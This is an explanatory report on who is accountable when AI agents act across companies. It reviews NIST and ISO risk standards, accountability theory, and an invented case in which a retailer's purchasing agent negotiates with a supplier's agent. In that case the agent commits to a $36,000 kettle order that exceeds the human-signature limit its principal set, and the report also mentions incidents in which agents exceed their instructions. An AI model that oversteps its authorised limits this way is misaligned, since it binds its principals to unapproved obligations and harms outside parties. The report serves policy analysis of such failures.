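# Who is accountable when AI agents act across several organisations

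## Accountability, risk-management standards and AI agents explained

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model plans a task, takes a step using an outside tool, observes the result and repeats. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers, process insurance claims and negotiate prices. Several organisations are usually involved in each one. A laboratory trains the model, a vendor builds the agent, a business deploys it, and the agent may then deal with another organisation's software. If this leads to a loss, people will want to know who has to explain it and who can prevent the next one. The best-known standards for managing AI risk mostly presume that one organisation sets the scope, owns the risk and can apply the controls. That presumption may not hold for agents that trade and negotiate across company lines.

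### Accountability and the ideas near it

Much of the writing on accountability for AI goes back to a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article by Bovens about the European Union. Bovens described accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, regulator, auditor or board of directors. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed framework for applications built on language models, is stricter. It lists an actor, a forum, standards to judge by, a process for calling the actor to explain, and implications afterwards, and treats accountability as absent if any of the five is missing.

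An AI agent cannot itself be the accountable actor, so a person or an organisation has to answer on its behalf. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) argues that too often nobody can question today's AI or have a discussion with it, let alone sanction it.

Responsibility, in the narrow sense, is a duty that someone assigns in advance, and it can exist without accountability. Suppose a warehouse worker must check the cold-store temperature every night but skips the checks for a month, and the stock spoils. If no manager ever asks about the missed checks, the worker had a responsibility but answered to nobody for it.

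Liability is legal responsibility that carries a sanction or an obligation to pay, and it can fall on a party that did nothing wrong. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) explains that in the United States, anyone harmed by a product can bring a claim against any party in its supply chain, usually under strict liability, which means the court does not consider how careful the manufacturer was. A shop that sells a ladder with a hidden crack may have to pay even though it did not make the crack and could not have seen it.

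Causal attribution means finding out which agents, people or organisations produced an outcome. Even when it succeeds, it may identify someone who owes nothing. Many commercial systems, for example, depend on free software that volunteers maintain. An engineer might be quite certain that a bug in one such package misdirected a shipment, yet find that the volunteer never took on a duty to the shipper and offered the software under a licence that disclaims liability.

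The last combination matters most for agents. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) considers an official who uses software whose designer had their own priorities. The public can demand an answer from the official but not from the designer. The official is therefore accountable but may be unable to give a real explanation, and the paper calls this answerability formal, without substance. More generally, an accountability gap exists when harm occurs and no party is both answerable for it and able to explain or correct it.

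Writers disagree on how these ideas relate. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) treats both responsibility and liability as parts of accountability. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) draws on the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, who associated liability with law, answerability with organisations and responsibility with the professions. This matters in practice because a document that promises "accountability" for AI may be promising a named manager, a log file or an insurance policy, which serve different purposes.

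### Standards, management systems and profiles

A risk-management standard is a published method for working out what could go wrong, how likely and how bad it would be, what to do about it, and whether the remedy worked. The two main issuers of these standards for AI are the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). NIST, a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and organised it into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. ISO publishes ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on AI risk, jointly with the IEC, its sister body for electrical technology.

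*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication on information technology in general, describes the usual approach to managing risk. The parts of an enterprise keep registers of their risks and pass them upwards into one profile for the whole enterprise, which senior leadership oversees. This is a sensible design for a company with many departments, but it leaves open what to do about a risk that arises between two companies with separate leadership.

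A management system is the standing set of policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run an activity. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies one for AI, and an organisation can hire an independent auditor to certify that it conforms. The certificate covers the organisation's own procedures, but not any particular decision by an agent or the procedures of a trading partner.

A profile adapts a general framework to one technology, sector or use. NIST published a profile for generative AI in 2024 and is preparing one for critical infrastructure. NIST's topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists a concept note for the critical infrastructure profile.

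The odd title of that page comes from a change of vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order of 29 September that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal agencies' language. Giella (2026) reported in December, in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, that some agencies still wrote "AI". In US government documents from that autumn, SI means what earlier documents called AI, and does not imply that a system surpasses human ability. NIST (2026) released a draft "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0" for public comment on 9 December, to succeed the 2023 framework.

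Most of these documents are voluntary. NIST cannot fine a company for ignoring its framework, and ISO cannot make anyone seek a certificate. A framework or standard becomes binding when a customer's contract or a law requires it. Even guidance on serious incidents is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the US cybersecurity agency (CISA), sets out ten practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions, including notifying the government and coordinating with affected parties.

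NIST treats the division of duties among companies as unresolved. It held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying responsibilities across model developers, deployers and users as an area for future work.

### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. If someone asks it to restock a shop, it can draft an order, but nothing is ordered until a person reads the draft and sends it.

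An agent removes the need for that person. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, divide an agent into three parts. The model produces the plan. A piece of software around it, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back in as new text. Further software, the scaffold, gives the model access to particular tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a payment service. The cycle then runs as follows. The model writes that it should check stock levels; the harness queries the stock database; the figures go back to the model; the model writes that the shop is short of kettles and that the next step is to search for suppliers; and so on until the task ends or something stops it. ("Plan" is a convenient word here. Reid and colleagues mean only that the model's output resembles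 what a planning human would write.)

How much a human sees depends on how the builder or deployer configures the harness. The harness can pause for approval before every purchase, only before large ones, or never. An agent may also hand part of its task to other agents. This creates a delegation chain, in which authority passes from the principal (the person or organisation the first agent acts for) to that agent and then to further agents.

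Two features of this design make an agent's actions harder to explain afterwards. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a 2026 guide that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, notes that identical prompts can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random and its surroundings change. Running the agent again may therefore not reproduce the mistake. The guide also warns that tools may do much of an agent's work outside the boundary that its operator monitors. It recommends using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

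### The parties behind one action

The model developer trains the language model. The agent provider builds an agent, often on another firm's model, and supplies it to others. Microsoft and Amazon, for example, both sell agent platforms. The deployer uses the agent under its own authority and is usually also the principal. The user, often the deployer's employee, gives the agent its instructions. A tool operator runs a service that the agent calls, such as a database, a payment system or a marketplace. The counterparty is another organisation, or its agent, that the agent deals with. Affected outsiders take no part but bear some of the harm. One firm can hold several of these roles, as when a model developer sells agents built on its own model.

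Existing lists tend to be shorter. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address developers, vendors and operators. Gabison and Xian cover model providers, agent providers, platforms and principals. Reid and colleagues emphasise the counterparty, sorting deployments by whether one organisation governs every agent, several organisations share agreed rules, or no common authority exists. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) makes the best argument for including the outsider, which is that people who suffer harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum that demands an explanation.

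### A purchasing agent and an unwanted order

The examples throughout come from one invented case. A retailer buys a purchasing agent from a software vendor, and the agent runs on a model that an AI laboratory trained and hosts. A buyer at the retailer tells the agent to find 2,000 kettles for the winter and get a good price held. Company policy allows the agent to reserve stock at an agreed price but requires a human signature on any purchase above $10,000. The agent finds a supplier on an online marketplace and negotiates with the supplier's own agent. They settle on $18 a kettle, or $36,000 in total.

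The marketplace's order form has a field labelled "authorised". The retailer uses the word for an order its agent has permission to negotiate and reserve, while the supplier uses it for an order the customer has approved for payment. The field accepts only yes or no, and the form doesn't define the term. The retailer's agent enters yes. The supplier's agent accepts the order, allocates the stock and books a lorry. Under the marketplace's terms, an accepted order binds both sides. By the time the buyer opens the invoice on Friday, the kettles are on the road, and a small shop that has never dealt with the retailer has lost a delivery due from the same stock.

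The case is slightly ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart, within limits that Walmart sets, but humans still negotiate for the suppliers. They regard using agents on both sides as a near-term extension. They also single out "authorised" as a label that can mean different things to each side of a deal, and point out that a common form does not help if the two sides interpret its fields differently. Neither log shows an error in such a case, because each agent follows its own side's definition. Once the supplier has acted on the order, the retailer cannot reverse it alone.

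Each party holds some of the evidence:

| Party | Position | Records it holds |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Model developer | Text sent to the model and its replies, under the vendor's account, for a limited time |
| Software vendor | Agent provider | The agent's standing instructions, its software version and a log of each step |
| Retailer | Deployer and principal | Spending policy, the agent's permissions, the purchasing manual, the invoice |
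| Buyer | User | The instruction typed on Thursday |
| Marketplace | Tool operator | Messages between the two agents, the order form, the terms of trade |
| Supplier | Counterparty | Its own agent's log, its order manual, stock and delivery records |
| Small shop | Affected outsider | A notice that its delivery will not arrive |

Anyone who compared the retailer's purchasing manual with the supplier's order manual would find the mismatch in minutes, but nobody has both. The marketplace has the complete exchange between the agents, which includes the word "yes" but neither company's definition of it.

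Finding the mismatch would largely settle attribution, but not fault. The retailer can point to a policy that forbade the purchase. The supplier can answer that its customer's agent declared the order authorised, and that it had no way to inspect the customer's policy. The vendor may say that the retailer configured the permissions, the laboratory that it supplied only text, and the marketplace that it offered a neutral form to two businesses free to ask each other what they meant. Small changes in the facts would shift the blame. The retailer would look careless if the vendor's manual had warned that the field needs a human decision, and the supplier would look careless if it had seen the retailer use "authorised" for mere reservations before. Those facts, too, are in different companies' files, and the small shop that lost its kettles does not know that most of those companies exist.

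## What existing standards say about who is accountable

Before switching on the purchasing agent, a manager at the retailer could consult six well-known documents to find out who would answer for its mistakes. Two of them, ISO 31000 and the COSO enterprise risk framework, cover risks of every kind. The other four cover AI: ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and that framework's 2024 profile for generative AI. All six clearly set out who does what inside the retailer. They give much less guidance on dealings between the retailer and the kettle supplier, although more than their critics tend to acknowledge.

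### Who sets the scope, accepts the risk and audits

Much of the AI guidance derives from ISO 31000, *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), a general-purpose standard for "managing risk faced by organizations". It treats this as part of an organisation's own governance and leadership. The organisation defines the scope, decides how much risk it can tolerate and names the people who own each risk. It may also decide to keep a risk once it understands it. ISO/IEC 23894 adapts this approach to AI and leaves these duties with the organisation.

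A committee of five US accounting and finance associations wrote the COSO framework for boards and senior managers. The current version dates from 2017. Under the framework, management works out how much risk the company should take to pursue its strategy, and the board oversees the result.

ISO/IEC 42001 is the most demanding of the six because its main clauses are requirements, which an auditor can check. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces it in full as an Indian standard. Under clause 4.3, the organisation sets the boundaries of its own AI management system. Under clause 6.1.3, designated managers approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risk. Clause 9.2 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The certification body DQS explains that, for certification, an accredited third party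 verifies the system the organisation has built.

Users of NIST's framework may adopt as many of its recommended outcomes as they like. In NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the outcome numbered GOVERN 2.3 has executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. The 2024 profile keeps the same roles and adds suggested actions for twelve risk areas specific to generative AI. One of those areas concerns components that come from other firms. (NIST is revising the 2023 framework.)

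| Document | Who has the duties | Who sets the scope | Who accepts the remaining risk | Who audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | Any organisation | The organisation | Its decision-makers | The organisation reviews itself |
| COSO framework | A company's board and management | Management, under the board | Management, under the board | Usually internal auditors |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI | The organisation | Its decision-makers | The organisation reviews itself |
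| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that provide or use AI products or services | The organisation | Designated managers | Internal auditors, plus a certification body for a certificate |
| NIST framework | Organisations that design, develop, deploy, evaluate or acquire AI | The organisation | Executive leadership | Internal experts who did not build the system, independent assessors, or both |
| NIST generative AI profile | As in the framework | As in the framework | As in the framework | As in the framework |

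ISO/IEC 42001 defines an organisation as a company, charity, authority or similar body, "or part or combination thereof", so several firms could in principle set up one management system together. The standard would then require them to have a "top management", meaning people who direct and control the whole at the highest level. A joint venture has such people, and a marketplace with strict rules for its members might come close, but a retailer and a kettle supplier whose software interacted once on a marketplace do not have them.

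### What the third-party clauses require

The AI standards have whole clauses about other companies, which is the better objection to the single-organisation assumption. The fullest is Annex A.10 of ISO/IEC 42001. Its stated aim is that the organisation "remains accountable" when third parties take part at any stage of an AI system's life cycle, and that the parties share the risks appropriately.

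Section A.10 of ISO/IEC 42001 contains three controls. A.10.2 requires the organisation to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and third parties, and the guidance in Annex B adds that it should document every party involved and that party's role. A.10.3 requires a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. The guidance recommends monitoring riskier suppliers more closely and requiring corrective action when a supplied component does not work as intended. A.10.4 concerns customers. A vendor that identifies a risk in how customers will use its product can treat that risk by telling them, so that they can deal with it themselves.

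A company may leave out an Annex A control if it justifies the omission in a document called a statement of applicability. But it must follow clause 8.1, in the body of the standard, which requires it to control any outside product or service relevant to its AI management system.

NIST's equivalents are GOVERN 6 and MAP 4. GOVERN 6.1 calls for policies on the AI risks associated with third parties, and GOVERN 6.2 for contingency plans in case high-risk third-party data or AI systems fail. Under MAP 4, the organisation should map the risks of every component of its AI system, including third-party software and data, and document its controls over them. Mitratech's *The NIST AI RMF and Third-Party Risk*, a vendor's guide, also counts MANAGE 3 as a category on third-party risk.

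The two sets of clauses overlap a good deal. NIST published a crosswalk between its framework and the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, which pairs both halves of GOVERN 6 with the ISO guidance on allocating responsibilities and on suppliers. The match is loose for GOVERN 6.2, because neither piece of ISO guidance mentions a contingency plan. A company that follows only the ISO controls might therefore have a list of responsibilities and a supplier to contact, but lack the fallback that NIST expects for when a vendor's agent fails.

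These clauses are useful because companies can write them into contracts. The retailer can refuse to buy the purchasing agent unless the vendor promises to keep logs, give notice of model changes, help with investigations and fix faults. The vendor can ask the same of the AI laboratory. Suppose a bad software update had made the agent order 20,000 kettles instead of 2,000. The retailer could demand the vendor's logs, the vendor could demand the laboratory's, and one of those two suppliers would be obliged and able to fix the fault. Such contracts cover a large class of failures, so accounts of the accountability gap that ignore them overstate it.

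BSI's *Risk management — Guidelines* (2018), the British edition of ISO 31000, states in a foreword that it does not claim to include everything a contract needs, so the parties still have to write the contracts.

### Where the contracts run out

The suppliers described in the ISO guidance provide datasets, models, software components or entire AI systems, so the kettle supplier is not one of them. Its negotiating agent is part of a different AI system with a different owner. "Third parties" in A.10.2 is arguably broad enough to include the kettle supplier, and GOVERN 6.1 does not limit "third-party entities" to those under contract, so the retailer could write a policy on dealing with unfamiliar companies' agents. But it cannot allocate a responsibility to a company that has not agreed to take it. The marketplace's terms bind both sides to the order but give the retailer no right to read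 the supplier's order manual.

The standards are also hard to apply to agents that choose their tools as they work. ISO/IEC 42001 calls for an organisation to document the tools its AI system uses, and MAP 4 calls for it to map every component. Both are easy enough when the list exists before the agent starts work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) describes shared platforms on which staff at large financial firms build their own agents, and where the available tools vary from session to session. The payments company Stripe has one that connects to more than a thousand skills and tools. A firm can keep the list fixed by restricting its agents to approved tools, which is probably wise for purchases. Without that restriction, an agent can change tools faster than the standards allow for. Clause 8.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires a new risk assessment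 when significant changes occur, but there is no time for one when the agent picks a marketplace in the middle of a task.

Existing standards give people with no contract some ways to raise complaints. ISO/IEC 42001 counts anyone a decision can affect as an "interested party", and control A.8.3 gives such people a way to report harm. NIST goes further in MEASURE 3.3, which calls for processes that let affected communities report problems and appeal against outcomes. A shop that lost its stock could in theory use these provisions.

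On a close reading, the standards give the small shop less protection than they first appear to. Clause 4.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide which interested parties are relevant and which of their requirements to address. The standard's impact assessment covers individuals, groups and societies but does not expressly list other businesses, although NIST's MAP 5 does. Under NIST's MANAGE 1.4, a company should document the risks that remain for "downstream acquirers" and end users, but the small shop is neither. The retailer's managers can therefore follow the approval process correctly and still accept a risk that falls on a shopkeeper they have never heard of. The shopkeeper would have to find out whose AI was involved before knowing where to complain.

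Some failures also lie beyond any one party's controls, even when all the parties can identify each other. NIST comes close to acknowledging this in its introduction to the MAP function, where it says that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life cycle often lack full visibility or control over other parts, and that later decisions elsewhere can undermine good intentions. NIST's remedy is for each organisation to get better at anticipating and assessing such problems, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for examining the system as a whole.

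### What each company could truthfully certify

Suppose an auditor visits every company in the kettle case a week after the delivery, and suppose that each has done roughly what ISO/IEC 42001 asks of it. Each could make a true and favourable statement about itself:

| Company | What it could truthfully state | What the statement does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | It documented the model's limits, gave the vendor the documentation and kept logs | Deals made by the agents of the vendor's customers |
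| Software vendor | It tested the agent, described its intended use and told the retailer how to set permissions | Forms on marketplaces that the agent finds for itself |
| Retailer | It assessed the agent's risks, reviewed the vendor, set a $10,000 limit and had managers accept the remaining risk | The kettle supplier's definition of "authorised" |
| Marketplace | Its order form contains no AI, so any AI management system it has need not cover the form | The two meanings its customers give to one field |
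| Kettle supplier | Its agent accepted the order as its order manual provides | The retailer's spending policy |

An auditor could confirm each of these straightforward statements from the company's own files, but the retailer would still own 2,000 kettles that nobody had approved.

Clause 10.2 of the standard requires a company that finds a "nonconformity", meaning a requirement that it failed to fulfil, to deal with the consequences, determine the cause and act to stop it recurring. The retailer should record one, since a $36,000 purchase went through without a signature. It would soon see that its agent had answered yes to a question that a human should have answered, and it could change the agent's permissions that afternoon. The kettle supplier has nothing to record, because its agent did what the manual said. It will keep using its definition with the next customer, who may use the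 word as the retailer did.

### Studies that compare the frameworks with agent risks

Several researchers have tried to measure how well the standards fit agents. The largest of these studies is *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), from the AI auditing firm Eticas. The taxonomy divides AI risk into 10 categories and 70 active subcategories. Eticas auditors compared the subcategories by hand with 18 outside frameworks and graded each match as close or weak. For eight of the categories, the study reports the best match between any subcategory and each framework.

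Five of the 18 frameworks closely match the agent category, which covers autonomous use of tools and failures among several agents. NIST's main framework and the EU AI Act match it weakly, and the other eleven, including ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's generative AI profile, have no match. The paper attributes this to timing, because standards bodies work over several years and commercial agents arrived in about eighteen months. It says only frameworks from 2025 onwards cover agents directly, but its own table also gives a close match to AIR 2024, an older catalogue of risks taken from regulations and company policies.

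Galdon Clavell and colleagues found close matches to ISO/IEC 42001 in six of the eight categories, including privacy, security and governance, but left the entry for agents blank. The blank is some evidence of a gap in the standard, because the other matches show that their method can link its clauses to harms. However, ISO/IEC 42001 is a list of management duties, and a duty to assess all AI risks could cover agents without naming them. Galdon Clavell and colleagues themselves decline to treat a harm and a management activity as strictly equivalent. A more serious limitation is that the mapping covers only whether a framework addresses the risks of agents at all, so the result would be the same if every agent worked inside a single company. Eticas also designed the taxonomy, did the matching and sells audits, and the paper reports no check by outside coders.

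In *Beyond Task Success*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) looked at where controls take effect. They coded 15 research papers and nine official documents (mostly from ISO and NIST) on eight dimensions, including where control is located and what kind of evidence it leaves. The official documents set out obligations but did not specify where in a running system anyone should enforce them. The retailer's $10,000 limit, for example, existed in a policy, but no software compared it with the order form before the agent answered yes. Koch and Wellbrock chose their sources for relevance and did not aim to be exhaustive, so their result cannot show how often the problem occurs.

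*Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) surveys the definitions in eleven legal and policy instruments. It finds that NIST's framework has no separate definition of agentic AI, which is easy to verify. It also argues that the framework's testing methods suit fixed outputs and fail for systems that work out their own sequence of steps. That goes too far, since NIST's MEASURE 2.4 calls for monitoring the behaviour of AI systems in production as well as testing them beforehand.

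*Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) is the closest study to the problem of several organisations, though it is based on a model, not observations. It describes three kinds of software team, from conventional to heavily dependent on agents, and scores how well each team's arrangements would detect, contain and escalate failures in a fixed set of scenarios. Coverage was worse for teams that relied more on agents. The worst-covered serious failures arose between teams, when one team treated another's uncertain output as established fact.

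Iyer's real-world example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme in which an automated debt-recovery process treated people's averaged income as their actual fortnightly income and raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts. The problem closely resembles the one with "authorised", because one side produced an approximate value and the other acted on it as though it were exact. But Robodebt involved no language model, and Iyer's boundaries run between teams, which usually share a boss at some level. Iyer acknowledges that the main finding depends on the premise that teams built around agents lack named owners for these boundaries. The finding disappeared when Iyer removed that premise from the model.

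### Bank guidance that leaves agents out

US banking regulators' guidance on the risks of mathematical models excludes generative and agentic AI, which a footnote describes as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve issued the guidance, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. On 17 April 2026, it replaced guidance that dated from 2011.

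Because of the exclusion, SR 26-2's good advice on buying other firms' models does not formally apply to a bank's purchasing agent. SR 26-2 expects a bank to understand a vendor's product, have someone validate it and monitor its results, even if the vendor keeps its code, data and methods secret. It also asks banks to consider how models interact and whether several of them depend on the same data or assumptions, which would be sensible to consider for agents too.

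The same footnote tells banks to use their existing risk management and governance practices to choose suitable controls for anything the guidance leaves out, including agents. SR 26-2 is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for departing from it, though regulators may still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law. The agencies said they left agents out because the technology is novel, so the footnote is not evidence that they considered agents from several companies and found the problem too hard.

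Hsu, who formerly ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and colleagues argue that the exclusion has made it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents in the same terms. The agencies plan to ask the industry for information on generative and agentic AI. They had not yet done so as of 9 July, according to *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), an analysis by the consultancy CRA.

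### Poor application or the wrong unit

A defender of the standards could say that the retailer used them badly. ISO/IEC 42001 required it to assess what might go wrong, and a competent assessor would have worried about an agent filling in binding forms with undefined fields. The standard also invites companies to design controls beyond those in Annex A. IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, from an association of privacy professionals, describes the standard as light on detail and not prescriptive, so how much a company does depends on how careful it is. On this view, the remedy is better assessors, tougher auditors and spending limits enforced by software.

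We cannot tell from the clauses alone how often companies fall short in this way. An auditor may ask about counterparties even though no clause requires it, and two firms that trade regularly may already have agreed to share logs. Other companies may pay little attention to the standard once they are certified. To find out which is typical, someone would have to examine audit reports, contracts and incident records, or compare failures at certified and uncertified firms.

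Critics reply that the standards would leave something out even if organisations applied them perfectly, because every duty ends in a decision by one organisation's own management. They disagree on what unit would work better than the organisation. Iyer would name an owner for each boundary where one team relies on another's output. Hsu and colleagues prefer the individual deployment, which is a particular agent with its model, tools, credentials and single accountable owner, along with a record of what other agents may do on its behalf. This unit is smaller than a company, so it would describe the retailer's agent far more precisely, without including the kettle supplier's manual.

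The defenders have the better case on prevention, because the retailer could have avoided the unwanted order on its own by using existing clauses. A software block on purchases above $10,000 might not have worked, because by the retailer's definition the agent was only making a reservation. A reliable block would have had to stop the agent from committing to anything on a form whose terms nobody had checked, but that would have removed much of the reason for buying the agent.

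The critics are right about explanation and correction. The retailer needs the supplier's order manual to explain what happened and the supplier's consent to undo it, but full compliance with all six documents would not entitle the retailer to either.

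## Theory: why accountability weakens when several organisations share a task

Political theorists and economists described the retailer's problem decades before AI agents existed. When many people contribute to a bad outcome, it is hard to say who should answer for it, and each has less reason to prevent it. Most of this work concerns people inside one government or company, and only some of it applies to dealings between companies.

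### Many hands

The phrase "the problem of many hands" comes from Dennis Thompson's *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). It refers to the difficulty of holding any one official morally responsible for a government decision when many officials contribute to it in many ways. Thompson thought that the usual solutions, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone together, distort what responsibility means. He preferred to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome, acted freely and knew what they were doing.

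A later essay, Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017), shows that this method can rule out many excuses. Officials often say that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. If that excused one person, it would excuse everyone, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance of a mistake does not excuse an executive who should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. By this test, the retailer's managers bear some responsibility. They had never seen the supplier's order manual, but they could have expected that two companies would sometimes use a word differently.

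Thompson accepts that the method has a limit, because the damage from an oil spill or a banking crisis is often far greater than the individuals' mistakes seem to account for, even added together. Thompson therefore proposes naming overseers in advance to monitor how an organisation is set up and change it or recommend changes. If they neglect this job, it will be clear whom to blame, even if many people caused the disaster itself. Good overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because the people who know most about an organisation tend to have friends in it.

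The proposal also needs somebody with the authority to appoint the overseers. One of Thompson's cases is the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001. The commission examined several agencies, including the FBI, the CIA and the aviation regulator, and Congress could set it up because the agencies all belonged to one government. Nobody has similar authority over a retailer, a marketplace and a kettle supplier, unless a regulator or the marketplace takes on the job.

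Some philosophers doubt that there is any real shortfall of responsibility when many hands contribute to an outcome. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply to Thompson that conclusions that there is a shortfall are too quick and arise mainly from the method used to reach them. They may be right, since a philosopher with every log and manual from the kettle case could probably give each company its share of the blame. But accountability also requires a forum that can obtain those facts, and nobody in the kettle case can obtain them without a lawsuit.

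Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers in a 1996 essay, which she and three co-authors revisited in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. She identified the problem at four levels. No single person at a software company makes all the development decisions. Different teams write parts of a program and add code from elsewhere. The program interacts with other programs, which may be unreliable. Hardware can also fail, and its failures may be hard to tell apart from bad code. Nissenbaum also warned that people tend to stop looking for a responsible human once they have blamed the computer, which she compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting.

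Machine learning further complicates accountability, according to the 2022 article. When a company builds on a ready-made model, many people have already contributed to that model, and its developers intended it for general use. If the model then fails at a specific job such as buying kettles, the developer may have said too little about its limits, or the company may have tested it too little. The article still describes tracing such harms as a solvable technical challenge.

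*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) summarises work by Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) on algorithmic supply chains, which argues that as AI systems become more complex and modular, responsibility for developing, deploying and operating them falls on many actors instead of a single organisation. It adds that researchers have documented relatively little about how the companies involved relate to one another, so evidence for the theory is still limited.

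A business at the end of such a chain may never hear about a risk that began further up. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives several reasons. A supplier may keep what it knows confidential, or may not realise that it has created a risk. The risk may also come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and appear only once the business starts to use the system. The paper calls the result "accountability fragmentation", and proposes dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems fairer than blaming the last company in the chain, but somebody would have to establish all four facts about every company.

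### Why sharing a loss discourages prevention

In 1982 the economist Bengt Holmström analysed how shared work affects incentives, a problem he called "moral hazard in teams". Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears part of the loss. Holmström showed that if team members divide the whole result of their work among themselves, and nobody can observe how hard each one tried, in general no way of dividing it gives every member enough reason to try.

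Suppose a failure would cost two firms $100,000, split equally, and has a 50% chance of happening. Either firm can buy a check for $12,000 that lowers the chance by 20 percentage points. The check reduces the expected loss by $20,000, so it is worth buying for the two firms together. But the firm that buys it gets only half of that saving, $10,000, and ends up $2,000 worse off. This is true whether or not the other firm buys a check, so neither does.

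| Who checks | Chance of failure | Expected loss | Cost of checks | Expected total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 50% | $50,000 | $0 | $50,000 |
| One firm | 30% | $30,000 | $12,000 | $42,000 |
| Both firms | 10% | $10,000 | $24,000 | $34,000 |

If both checked, each would expect to pay $17,000 instead of $25,000. But each would expect to pay only $15,000 if it left the checking to the other.

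Splitting the loss differently would not get both firms to check, because a $12,000 check pays for itself only if a firm bears more than 60% of the loss, and they cannot both do so. Another approach is to put the loss on whichever party can prevent it most cheaply. Gabison and Xian note that this could favour making AI providers liable, since users may be unable to spot or fix a defect. In the example, this approach would get one firm to check and reduce the total cost to $42,000, which is still $8,000 more than necessary.

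If each firm had to pay the full $100,000, both would check, because a firm that paid for a check would get the whole $20,000 saving. But together they would pay $200,000 for a $100,000 loss, so someone outside the team, perhaps a government collecting a fine, would have to take the extra $100,000. Both firms would also have a strong reason to hide their failures.

The result depends on the cost of the check, what the firms can observe, their relationship, and how many of them share the loss. If the check cost $9,000, each firm would buy it. If each could observe whether the other had checked, they could sign a contract requiring both to do so, although Gabison and Xian point out that legislators and courts first have to make clear who is liable for what. Firms that trade with each other for years can also take their business elsewhere if a partner is careless. The problem is most serious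 among strangers, and it grows with the number of firms. If five companies split the loss equally, a check that saved $20,000 would be worth only $4,000 to the one that bought it.

The incentive to check disappears when the loss falls on an outsider. Suppose the small shop bears the whole $100,000 and nobody compensates it. Neither firm saves anything by checking, so neither would pay even $1 for a check. A contract between the two firms would not help, because both are content with things as they are. Even sharing every log and trusting each other completely would give them no financial reason to protect the shop.

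Sometimes the companies even gain from the harm. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations that adopted pricing algorithms. Margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors, although the algorithms had no explicit way to communicate. Drivers paid more, and the stations had little reason to investigate. The algorithms were not language-model agents, but the case shows that automated systems can settle into a pattern that benefits their owners at other people's expense.

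All these calculations are about firms, which respond to money. An AI agent loses nothing when an order goes wrong. A principal normally controls a human agent through monitoring, rewards and punishments. Gabison and Xian observe that to control software the same way, the principal would have to understand what "motivates" it or assume that it responds to human incentives. A penalty for a bad order therefore has to fall on a company, whose staff must find the fault and change the AI agent.

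### Singular, federated and open governance

The severity of these problems depends partly on which rules the organisations share. Reid and colleagues, from Australia's Gradient Institute, built their August 2026 framework around this. They sort deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

| Kind of governance | What the agents have in common | Basis for trust | Example |
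|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs all of them | The organisation knows where each agent came from | The retailer's stock agent asks its purchasing agent for kettles |
| Federated | Several organisations accept one set of rules | The rules bind every participant | The retailer's and supplier's agents negotiate on the marketplace |
| Open | No central authority, at most some voluntary standards | Each side verifies the other's claims, or has no basis for trust | The retailer's agent finds an unknown seller's agent on the open web |

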